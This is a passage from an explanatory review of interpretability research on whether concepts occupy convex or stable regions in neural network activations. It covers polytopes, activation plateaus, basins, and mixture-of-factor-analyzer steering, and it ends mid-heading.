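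They also calculated the fraction of each class that falls inside a concept's region, and compared it with the true fraction that has the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. It was 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the score that Kim and colleagues derive from concept activation vectors. This comparison favours regions, because Kim and colleagues' score measures whether moving towards a concept increases the network's output for a class, which need not match how many members of the class have the concept. A fairer comparison would count the class members on the concept's side of the flat boundary.

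The difference in accuracy is better evidence, but its size depends on the layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite Cover's theorem to explain why linear classifiers do worse in deep layers, which often have fewer dimensions. This fits the digit network, whose second-to-last layer has only five dimensions. If each digit formed one tight cluster there, a flat boundary could generally produce 764 of the 1,024 ways to divide the ten clusters into two groups. About a quarter of the concepts made by grouping digits would need a boundary that isn't flat.

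The explanation doesn't fit the bird network, because its second-to-last layer has 2,048 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate any grouping of 200 clusters or any labelling of 400 training examples. If a linear classifier does badly on unseen birds, it must have found a boundary that generalises poorly, and a different fitting method might have found a better one. An appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) repeats the bird experiment with another network, ResNet-50. The kernel classifiers reached 89% accuracy and the linear ones 87%, so curved boundaries added very little.

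The paper's medical example supports the same conclusion. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, and found that they could distinguish each of the five grades doctors use with 90–100% accuracy from one layer's activations, using a linear kernel, which draws flat boundaries. The middle grades lie between the others on the clinical scale, as "lukewarm" lies between cold and hot, but a single flat boundary still separated each of them from the rest. The layer therefore doesn't seem to place the grades along one line.

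### Vectors built from the boundary

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses the boundary between two concepts to find a direction. If the concepts are birds and boats, the method pairs each bird activation with the nearest boat activation, and each boat with the nearest bird. It keeps a pair only if its bird is the nearest bird to some boat and its boat is the nearest boat to some bird. If birds lie at 0 and 1 on a line and boats at 3 and 5, it keeps only the pair at 1 and 3. It then takes the unit vector from boat to bird in each remaining pair and fits one vector that aligns as closely as possible with all of them.

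Walker compared boundary vectors with concept activation vectors in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. For almost every pair of digits, a small step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more than a step along the activation vector did. However, Walker's formula for the activation vectors has no threshold, so their boundaries must pass through the origin, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

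The boundary vectors also did better in a test of addition, in which the vector from 3 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 1 should resemble the vector from 3 to 1. Differences between the digits' average activations would pass this test exactly, whatever the shape of the regions, so success is weak evidence about boundaries.

A single vector can represent a concept well only if the concept's activations are fairly homogeneous. Walker gives three reasons they might not be: the network may not yet have identified the concept at that layer, the concept may contain an important sub-concept, or the network may use the concept in a nonlinear way. Walker checked for this with Euclidicity, a topological measure that estimates how far an activation's surroundings depart from flat space. Euclidicity was fairly uniform inside the digits' clusters and higher at their edges. The vectors generally had more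 effect when the two digits' clusters had similar Euclidicity, and less when the boundary between them was more complex.

This check can detect irregularities within a cluster, but it can't determine whether a concept is convex. A concept made up of two smooth clusters, or one shaped like a crescent, could pass because the surroundings of each activation would look regular. The digits were also an easy case, since the network had learned to separate them and Walker examined a layer just before the output.

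### How labels and classifiers affect the answer

The results differ partly because the studies tested different concepts. Tětková and colleagues mostly tested classes that a classifier had been fitted to separate, and such classes are more likely to form compact regions. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested attributes that cut across classes, such as stripes, which are more likely to be scattered. The results don't show that the two groups would have disagreed if they had tested the same concepts.

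The same activations can also seem more or less scattered depending on how finely the labels divide a subject. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) groups the activations of seven language models into clusters and compares the clusters with emotion labels. Getting close to the best possible match took substantially more clusters for 28 emotions than for seven or four broader categories.

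The choice of classifier matters because a concept's region can be convex even when its activations are scattered. If the drawing of the four animals had a third dimension, with tigers and zebras at a height of 1 and lions and cows at 0, a flat boundary at 0.5 would separate the striped animals. "Striped" would then be a half-space with a perfect Euclidean score. But tigers and zebras would still be in separate clusters, each closer to the lions and cows than to the other. If links joined only the nearest clusters, every route from a tiger to a zebra would pass through an unstriped animal, and those pairs would have a low graph score.

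A linear classifier would find one convex region here, while a clustering method would find two groups. Both results would be right, because the classifier describes where the network could draw the boundary and the clustering describes where activations occur. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one convex region can usually contain two separate groups.

A flat boundary is also weak evidence that the network represents a concept in a simple way. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites work showing that a linear probe can read very complex properties even from random features, given a large enough set of features.

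### Large language models

Very little of this evidence comes from large language models. The only language model Tětková and colleagues studied was RoBERTa, an early model with 768-dimensional activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar left large language models to future work, and their only test on language used a small network trained on film reviews. Their classifier detected positive adjectives with 87% accuracy, but all the examples without positive adjectives came from a collection of poems, so it may have learned to recognise poetry instead.

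*PoolBench* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Both kinds of probe were almost perfect on easy concepts, such as the register of a text, and close to chance on hard ones, which were mostly syntactic. If the hard concepts were scattered so that only a curved boundary could separate them, the neural networks should have done better, unless they had too few examples to learn from. This is evidence that concepts in these models don't need curved boundaries, but a concept could still be scattered, because several clusters can lie on the same side of a flat boundary.

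Measuring convexity is harder in a language model than in an image classifier, partly because a word's activation depends on its context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) treats each concept as a cloud of points and studies how context moves it. In six families of models, context moved each concept differently, and the differences were related to the words' concreteness. A region for "bird" estimated from one kind of sentence might therefore miss the word's activations in another, so a convexity test would need to sample many contexts.

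Researchers also have to decide which labels to use, since a language model's output classes are tokens rather than concepts. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) starts from clusters of activations and uses a classifier to judge, from example tokens and contexts, whether each cluster is semantic or syntactic. Testing such clusters for convexity would avoid choosing the concepts in advance, but some clustering methods determine the regions' shape in advance. For example, the common method *k*-means assigns each activation to the nearest cluster average, which makes every region convex for the same reason that Gärdenfors's prototypes do.

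## Regions where the model's output barely changes

Regions found with labels or clustering methods depend partly on the researcher's choices. One way to reduce this dependence is to group points in the latent space that the network processes alike. Researchers have tried this with polytopes, inside which a network acts as a single linear function, and with stable regions, inside which small changes barely alter the output.

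### Polytopes

Each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary. The neuron is on (its output is positive) on one side of the boundary and off (its output is zero) on the other. If the input space is a plane, three neurons give three lines, which generally cut the plane into seven pieces. Inside each piece the same neurons are on, so the layer multiplies every point by the same matrix and adds the same vector. Later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones, but every piece is still convex and flat-sided. Some pieces extend to infinity.

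Suppose a small network computes ReLU(*x* − 1) + ReLU(*y* − 1). The lines *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 divide the plane into four polytopes. In the lower-left one, both neurons are off and the output is always 0. In the upper-right one, both are on and the output is *x* + *y* − 2. So the output changes at a constant rate within each polytope, but that rate can be zero or very large.

A layer of 4,096 such neurons reading from 4,096 dimensions generally creates 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ polytopes, a number with more than 1,200 digits. A straight path crosses far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that in networks with random weights, the average number of polytopes along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of patterns stays far below the theoretical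 maximum during training, even on tasks where more would help. But a large network has so many neurons that a single path can still cross thousands of boundaries.

Most language models have no exact polytopes, because their attention uses a softmax and their activation functions are smooth, unlike ReLU. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by proving bounds for an idealised transformer. Experimenters usually just record whether each neuron's output is positive.

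### The polytope lens

The polytope lens, proposed in 2022, treats polytopes as the basic units for explaining a network. It was motivated by the observation that a direction's meaning can change with scale. Multiplying an activation by a large number can switch later neurons on or off. Scaling up an image classifier's activation for a cougar in this way made the network label the image a cheetah. Within a single polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so a direction has a fixed effect.

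A single polytope is much too small to be the concept "bird". The activations from two photographs of birds will almost never fall in the same polytope, and most polytopes contain no activation from any real photograph. The proposal therefore treated a concept as a group of nearby polytopes. Two polytopes that share a face differ in the state of one neuron, so they usually transform activations in similar ways. The number of neurons in different states gives a rough distance between any two polytopes.

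If this is right, boundaries should be more densely packed between concepts than within them. In an image classifier, more neurons switched per unit of distance between photographs of different classes than between photographs of the same class, especially in later layers. The difference was small but statistically significant. Boundaries should also be dense where scaling an activation changes its class, but the dense boundaries mostly formed a shell near the origin, and many class changes happened further out, where boundaries were sparse.

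A method that assigns every activation to one group of polytopes needs a separate group for each combination of concepts, such as "duck" and "sunny" in a photograph of a duck on a sunny day, or some further way of breaking groups into parts. A sparse code can instead use a separate feature for each concept. The same experiments found directions that kept largely one meaning across many polytopes, so accounting for polytopes doesn't make directions redundant.

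### Plateaus around real activations

Another approach measures how much the model's output changes instead of looking at individual neurons. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, at the last token of ten-token texts. They rotated each activation in random directions and ran the rest of the model. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, and they called this flat stretch an activation plateau. The same rotations had more effect on random points, which showed no plateau.

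The experiment tested a prediction about superposition. A network that computes with overlapping features over many layers has to remove false readings, like the 0.31 in the pentagon example, before they build up, so small disturbances should barely change its output. The researcher Lawrence Chan objected that the results don't require superposition, since they would also follow if the model works correctly and represents concepts as directions. Heimersheim and Mendel themselves warn that the plateaus may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar activations.

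They also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after he and Lee introduced a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the work to models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts and recorded the activation after the first layer at the last token of each, *A* and *B*. They then ran the first prompt again and replaced *A* with a point on the straight line from *A* to *B*. The change in output is

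*d*(α) = |*F*(*A*) − *F*(*A* + α(*B* − *A*))|

where *F* stands for the remaining layers, α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 evenly spaced values, and the bars denote the distance between two final-layer activations. Dividing by *d*(1) makes every curve end at 1.

For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the typical curve stayed low, rose steeply and then levelled off. Curves were steeper in larger models. They were almost straight in models with random weights and became steeper during training. The smaller OLMo model's curves stopped getting steeper earlier in training than the larger one's.

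Janiak and colleagues also took a two-dimensional slice through three real activations and coloured each point by which of the three activations' outputs its own output resembled. In an untrained OLMo-7B the colours blended smoothly, but during training they separated into solid blocks with increasingly sharp edges. In a few slices, existing regions appeared to split.

The researchers measured activations and scores from before the softmax, so the softmax could not distort the measured sharpness. They also found the steepest slope of each curve before taking the median, so pooling many paths could not distort it either.

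They compared stable regions with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B by counting how many of the last layer's gates, which act much like on/off neurons, had a different sign at the two ends of a path. Usually hundreds or thousands did, although the output typically jumped only once. This count is a lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that flips and then flips back. A stable region therefore seems to contain a great many polytopes, which is the kind of grouping the polytope lens needed.

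Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Their evidence for the size of the regions is indirect, because the output could barely change over a long distance in one direction even if a boundary were close in another. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since it found that the boundaries in image classifiers lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces.

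### How layers build a plateau

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus through GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the attention outputs at their average along the path hardly changed the curves, but freezing the feed-forward outputs instead made the plateaus disappear. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without the usual rescaling of activations.

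Many layers can together produce a nearly sharp threshold even if no single layer has one. Suppose each layer moves a point at position *t* between two activations to 3*t*² − 2*t*³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pushes other points away from the middle. Over five layers, a point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, while one that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.97.

Depth could therefore explain part of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B, but it can't explain a difference between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers.

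Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that neurons switched on and off more densely at the plateau boundary, and that the feed-forward parts were more sensitive to their input there. These results link plateaus to the polytope lens's prediction about dense boundaries. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien, 2023) reports a similar finding for networks trained to classify. A classifier's decision boundaries separate labels, but it is less obvious what the boundaries in a language model separate.

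### Predictions or concepts

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. They wrote three pairs of "dissimilar" prompts and three pairs of "similar" ones. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, the dissimilar pairs gave two flat stretches with a jump between them, and the similar pairs gave nearly straight lines.

The dissimilar pairs differ mainly in what is likely to come next. One is "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. The same words can follow "breathtaking" and "spectacular", which are one of the similar pairs. So the comparison doesn't show whether the regions correspond to concepts or to next-token predictions. The contrast between similar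 and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that these models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts, which also fits the view that the regions correspond to predictions.

Their larger search supports this. Among the unrelated prompts, the pairs with the gentlest curves always ended in the same token, and those with the steepest always ended in different ones. Many of the gentle pairs shared only a final "the" or comma. The method itself makes the last token important, because one layer gives its activation little opportunity to incorporate information from earlier words. The patched run also keeps the first prompt's activations for the earlier tokens. For unrelated prompts, the end of the path therefore combines the second prompt's last token with the first prompt's context, so the output there may not match what the model would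 produce for the second prompt.

The straight lines are also hard to interpret. If two similar prompts lie on one plateau, the output should barely change between them. But after division by *d*(1), a path along which the output moves steadily by 1 unit looks the same as one along which it moves steadily by 100. Janiak and colleagues interpret a straight line between similar prompts as a sign that the prompts share a region, and straight lines in untrained models as a sign that there are no regions. Both interpretations could be correct, but confirming them would require the undivided distances.

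A more informative test would use prompts ending in "robin", "heron" and "boat" for which the model makes similar next-token predictions. If "bird" is a stable region, the model's output should jump along the path from "robin" to "boat" but not along the path from "robin" to "heron". Researchers would need to measure this effect later in the text, where the model uses the fact that a robin is a bird.

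The points along a path may also never occur in use. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word with a mixture of the starting vectors for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether the result was red, its answer moved smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" grew. It still counted every mixture as a fruit, which is consistent with a convex region for "fruit". But when they asked for the most common colour, the leading answer went from "red" to "green" to "yellow".

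Marro and colleagues interpret this as the model knowing of something between the two fruits. A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green, so "green" may be the second most likely answer for each and become the most likely when the probabilities of the other two colours fall. The smooth transition from yes to no is evidence against a sharp boundary for these words, although a graph of probabilities is not the best measure of sharpness.

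### Plateaus and sparse features

If an activation is a sum of a few features, researchers should be able to build a realistic one from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tried this in two ways in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). The simple version replaced each active feature of a real activation with another that is active about equally often, and kept the original strengths. The structured version also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

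In one test, the researchers moved real activations towards various targets in steps of 0.5 units and recorded when the output changed fastest. This happened after an average of 41 steps for real targets, 43 for structured ones, 50 for simple ones and 52 for random points, so the structured activations seemed almost real. In another test, they started from each kind of activation and moved towards random points. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, which the structured activations only partly reproduced. Simple activations had the least flat surroundings, even compared with random points.

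An activation can therefore have plausible features in plausible amounts and still not be on a pronounced plateau. The result also suggests that a plateau depends on a whole combination of features, so it is probably not the region of a single concept such as "bird". Further tests indicated that the autoencoder's reconstruction errors contributed very little to the difference.

Single concepts may still affect the shape of a plateau's edge. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an early activation can rotate along each of two directions, such as wealth and gender, before the output changes by a set amount. They used these two distances as the units of a pair of axes, then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the directions. The edge closely fitted the curve

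*x*^*p* + *y*^*p* = 1

If *p* is 2, the curve is part of a circle and neither direction is special. As *p* grows, the curve approaches a square. In that limit, each concept has its own threshold and the plateau is an intersection of half-spaces, much like Xiong's concepts.

| Source of the directions | Average *p* in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| Contrasting examples of a concept | 2.42 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
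| Search for directions with a large effect | 2.21 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 |
| Random | 2.03 |

Directions from contrasting examples also gave values above 2 in five other models. Their median in Gemma was 2.3, which means an equal mixture of two directions has to move only about 5% further than a single direction to reach the plateau's edge, compared with 41% further in a square. The model's output does seem to change sooner along concept directions than along mixtures of them, but in cross-section its plateaus look much more like circles than polytopes.

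The true value could be higher if the directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions away from those features. However, when they searched for directions with the highest *p*, early results included many that didn't behave like features, so a high value doesn't identify a concept by itself. They also found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, which complicates the earlier exception for Gemma.

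### Basins for refusals and languages

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing for concept regions in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations around circles centred on the origin and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. They call a stretch where the output changes slowly a basin and a stretch where it changes quickly a barrier. Two real activations generally lay in separate basins, while two synthetic activations with similar statistics usually shared one. In every model tested, the barrier between a random real pair was higher than the barrier between a random synthetic pair at least 94% of the time.

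Some basins seem to correspond to kinds of behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many activations had two basins along the refusal direction, with refusals in one and compliant replies in the other. When Finlayson and colleagues moved only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin in a slice through the latent space of Llama 3.1 8B, and the English basin was the largest.

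They then used the basins to improve steering from English to Chinese. For each activation, they chose the strength of the steering vector that would land the activation at the slowest point of the next basin. The table compares this with a fixed strength that they had tuned on other Wikipedia text.

| Model's top choice of next token | Fixed strength | Landing in the basin |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 69.1% |
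| Clearly not Chinese, on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Chinese, on other web text | 74.8% | 77.9% |
| Clearly not Chinese, on other web text | 8.2% | 6.6% |

The gains are statistically significant but small. They support the idea that the position of a boundary matters, because the method located the basins without using information about which language the model produced. Some of the gain may come simply from adjusting the strength for each activation, so a useful control would be a rule that does this without using the basins.

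It is also unclear whether the language basins are regions in the full space. When Finlayson and colleagues drew a slice through three random activations, each activation had its own basin, whatever its language. Two English words can therefore share a basin in a slice chosen to show languages but be separated by a barrier in another. "English" might be a large region with many smaller ones inside it, but a few slices can't establish its outline. Language is also an unusual concept because it largely determines which tokens can come next.

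### Boundaries between ordinary inputs

Varying the input avoids the problem of artificial activations. People often find two sounds or colours easier to tell apart if they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar effect in six language models by placing different numbers in the same sentences and comparing the activations.

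Cacioli tested whether distances between activations for the numbers from 4 to 20 depended only on the ratio of the two numbers or were also larger for pairs on opposite sides of 10. Adding extra distance across 10 improved the fit at every layer in the main range, in all six models. The effect was stronger at 100 and absent at 15. For temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, adding extra distance across the boundary between cold and hot, at about 22 °C, made the fit worse on average in every model.

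The number of digits changes at 10 and 100, but nothing about the written form changes at 22. Cacioli concludes that the form of the input can produce a boundary without any knowledge of the category. All the models showed the extra distance, but only Gemma and Qwen could reliably classify numbers as one-digit or two-digit.

The negative result for temperature is less conclusive. The extra distance had a fixed size, so the test could have missed a weaker boundary. The boundary between hot and cold also depends on the object, since 22 °C is hot for a fridge but cold for a bath. A fairer test would name the object and place the boundary accordingly.

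Cacioli also tested whether the boundary at 10 affects how Llama 3 8B Instruct compares numbers. Pushing activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, even though the boundary was clearly visible in the distances at that layer. A clear boundary in a layer's geometry may therefore have little influence on the model's output.

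## Regions where activations gather

Stable regions depend on how the rest of the network responds to an activation. Researchers can also define regions from the activations alone, because activations cluster in some parts of a latent space and leave most of it empty. Yudkowsky similarly advised drawing boundaries around dense areas of thingspace, but here the space is the network's own. Shafran and colleagues applied the idea to language models with an older statistical method, the mixture of factor analyzers.

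### A mixture of clouds

The method treats the activations at one layer as a mixture of many overlapping clouds, called components. Each component is densest at its centroid and thins out from there along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. A cloud can be long in some directions and thin in others, and in 4,096 dimensions a full description of its shape takes more than 8 million numbers. A factor analyzer uses only a few directions, ten in the main experiments, and treats all other variation as noise. Component *k* produces an activation as

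*h* = *μₖ* + *Wₖz* + noise

where *μₖ* is the centroid, the columns of *Wₖ* are the component's local directions, and *z* lists how far the activation lies along each of them. The noise has the same spread in every component. Rotating the local directions within the flat subspace they span, and adjusting *z* to match, leaves the cloud unchanged. The subspace therefore matters, but the individual directions are partly arbitrary.

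Training adjusts all the components together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Each component also gets a weight *πₖ*, which is its overall share of the activations. The responsibility of component *k* for an activation is the probability that the activation came from that component:

*Rₖ*(*h*) = *πₖpₖ*(*h*) / [*π₁p₁*(*h*) + *π₂p₂*(*h*) + …]

where *pₖ*(*h*) is the density of cloud *k* at *h*. A component's region is then the set of activations for which it has the highest responsibility. This gives each activation a two-part description, with the centroid as its rough position and the local offset *Wₖz* as its position within the region. The full formula adds up these descriptions for all components, weighted by responsibility, but a single component usually dominates.

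### One activation by hand

For example, two components in a plane might have equal weights, one local direction each, and noise of variance 1 along both axes. Component A has its centroid at (1, 1) and the local direction (1.73, 0), which adds 3 to its horizontal variance. Its variance is therefore 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so it forms a wide cloud. Component B has its centroid at (7, 1) and the local direction (0, 1.73), so it forms a tall cloud with variance 1 horizontally and 4 vertically.

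The activation (4, 2) is equally far from both centroids, so distance alone can't assign it to either. To compare the densities, we divide each squared deviation by the variance in that direction:

from A: 3²/4 + 1²/1 = 3.25

from B: 3²/1 + 1²/4 = 9.25

Each density is proportional to e raised to minus half of this number, with the same constant for both clouds. A's density is therefore e³, or about 20, times B's, so A's responsibility is 95% and B's is 5%. The activation belongs to A because it deviates from A's centroid mostly in the direction in which A varies.

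The estimate of *z* for component A is 1.73 × 3/4 = 1.30, so the local offset is (2.25, 0). The two-part description of the activation is therefore (1, 1) + (2.25, 0) = (3.25, 1), and the remaining (0.75, 1) counts as noise. The offset is only three quarters of the horizontal deviation because a quarter of A's horizontal variance is noise.

The boundary between the regions lies where the two sums are equal:

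(*x* − 1)²/4 + (*y* − 1)² = (*x* − 7)² + (*y* − 1)²/4

This simplifies to (*x* − 9)² − (*y* − 1)² = 16, a hyperbola with two branches. Along the horizontal line through the centroids, B's region runs from 5 to 13. A's region lies to the left of 5 and to the right of 13, so it has two separate pieces. The point (14, 1) belongs to A even though B's centroid is much closer, because A's density falls off more slowly in that direction.

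Few activations would occur at (14, 1), but the method still has to assign any that do to a component. Shafran and colleagues warn that the same happens in real models when an activation is unlike anything in the training text. The boundaries also depend on the weights, and so partly on which texts the researchers collect. If B were 20 times as common as A, the activation at (4, 2) would lie on the boundary. Regions of this kind need not be convex in general, but if all the clouds had the same shape, the squared terms would cancel, as they do for Gärdenfors's prototypes, and every region would be convex.

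### Narrow and broad regions

Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve mixtures to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B (layers 8 and 22) and Gemma-2-2B (layers 6 and 18). Each layer had three mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, and each mixture was trained on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of text. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then labelled a sample of the components, using 25 typical contexts for each. On a subset of 29 components, three human annotators agreed perfectly with one another and with the model.

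Some regions were narrow and contained a single token or a fixed phrase, such as one in Llama that contained the word "National" in various contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme, such as film genres or emotions. Only broad regions are plausible candidates for a concept such as "bird", since a narrow region for the token "bird" would leave out robins. With more components, a larger share of Gemma's regions were narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 components.

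Moving an activation to the centroid of the "National" region made words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. One of the region's local directions favoured "League" and "Football", and another favoured "Commission" and "Congress". These words often follow "National", so, as with stable regions, the grouping may reflect what the model is about to predict more than a concept.

Broad themes often extended over several components. For 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures, Shafran and colleagues found the three others with the nearest centroids and asked GPT-5-mini how many had the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. On average, 39% of neighbours shared the theme. If each neighbour had matched independently at that rate, 77% of components would have at least one matching neighbour and only 6% would have three,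 so the themes seem to be concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The instructions counted clearly related themes as shared, so the experiment would be more informative with a comparison group of randomly chosen components.

### Finding a variable

Two tasks from the MIB benchmark test whether a method can locate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. In RAVEL, the variables are an entity's continent, country and language. In MCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the correct answer. Both tasks replace the part the method selects with its value from another input and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

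Shafran and colleagues used desiderata-based masking (DBM), which learns from labelled examples, to select the relevant centroids and local directions. The benchmark also applies DBM to sparse autoencoders. The table compares the accuracies with those of principal component analysis (PCA), DBM without a mixture, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labels to learn the directions themselves.

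| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
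| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoders every time, but the comparison was uneven. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained new, small mixtures on the benchmark's own examples, with 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. The sparse autoencoders were trained on general text, so only a small part of their dictionaries would be relevant to these tasks.

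When the researchers allowed only centroids in Gemma, accuracy on RAVEL hardly changed (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country), but accuracy on MCQA fell from 80% to 39%. An entity's continent therefore seems to depend on which region the activation is in, while the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies inside its region.

However, a single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and doesn't divide the space, did as well as the mixture on RAVEL, so the RAVEL results don't favor regions over directions. On MCQA the single analyzer reached only 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, nearly matched the mixture in Gemma and beat it in Llama, so the single analyzer may have done poorly because it had too few directions.

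### Steering towards a centroid

Instead of adding a vector to an activation, Shafran and colleagues steer by moving it part of the way to a centroid:

new activation = (1 − α)*h* + α*μₖ*

They did this for 250 randomly chosen components in each setting, while the models continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the component. Each component's result is the harmonic mean of the two scores at the best value of α.

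In Gemma, the centroids' median score was about twice that of sparse-autoencoder features. In Llama it was about a third higher overall, although layer 8 was an exception. The centroids also beat most of the vectors made by subtracting average activations, a supervised method. They did worse than ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and worse than telling the model in the prompt what to discuss. Increasing the number of components did not consistently improve results.

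Steering worked about half as well when the researchers added the centroid as a vector (0.12 compared with 0.24, in one layer of Gemma). They conclude that a centroid is a position, not a direction. This would support treating concepts as regions, but the result has a simpler explanation. When activations cluster away from the origin, every centroid includes their shared average, so adding the centroid adds that average a second time. A fairer test would subtract the overall average from the centroid and add only the difference.

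The methods also steered towards different concepts, because each component and each feature had its own description. A broad theme such as films may be easier to bring into a conversation than a specific feature. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *MAxBench* by using the same six concepts for every method: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, steered towards them, and scored the text from 0 to 2. The score also reflects whether the text follows the instructions and gives varied examples.

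| Source of the steering | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component of a 9,000-component mixture | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Up to 16 sparse-autoencoder features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One factor analyzer fitted to the concept | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Points in all directions around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
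| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The mixture did better than the sparse autoencoder in two models and worse in the other two. For days of the week in Llama, it scored 0.32, while the sparse autoencoder scored 1.40 and the single factor analyzer 1.80. Appapogu and colleagues used only the component most closely associated with each concept, which puts the mixture at a disadvantage if a concept extends over several. The single analyzer did better than the mixture in three of the four models, but it had the advantage of being trained on examples of the concept. So treating "animals" as one cloud can work even when a mixture trained on general text doesn't put animals into one component.

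Results from models that process both images and text are more favourable. *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) fitted mixtures of 8,192 components to two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. When people rated 80 steered outputs, the median rating was 1.64 for centroids, 1.43 for prompting and about 0.3 for the two other steering methods.

Some components contained both image patches and words about the same thing, such as polar bears. These are better evidence of a concept than a region for "National", because a shared token can't explain them. But few components were mixed. Kachko and colleagues counted a component as mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% of its activations, and at most 6% met this definition at any layer. Images and text were mostly in different regions, but steering could cross between them. In an early layer of LLaVA, moving image activations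 towards centroids made up mainly of text scored 1.24, nearly as high as moving them towards image centroids (1.31).

### Judging the descriptions

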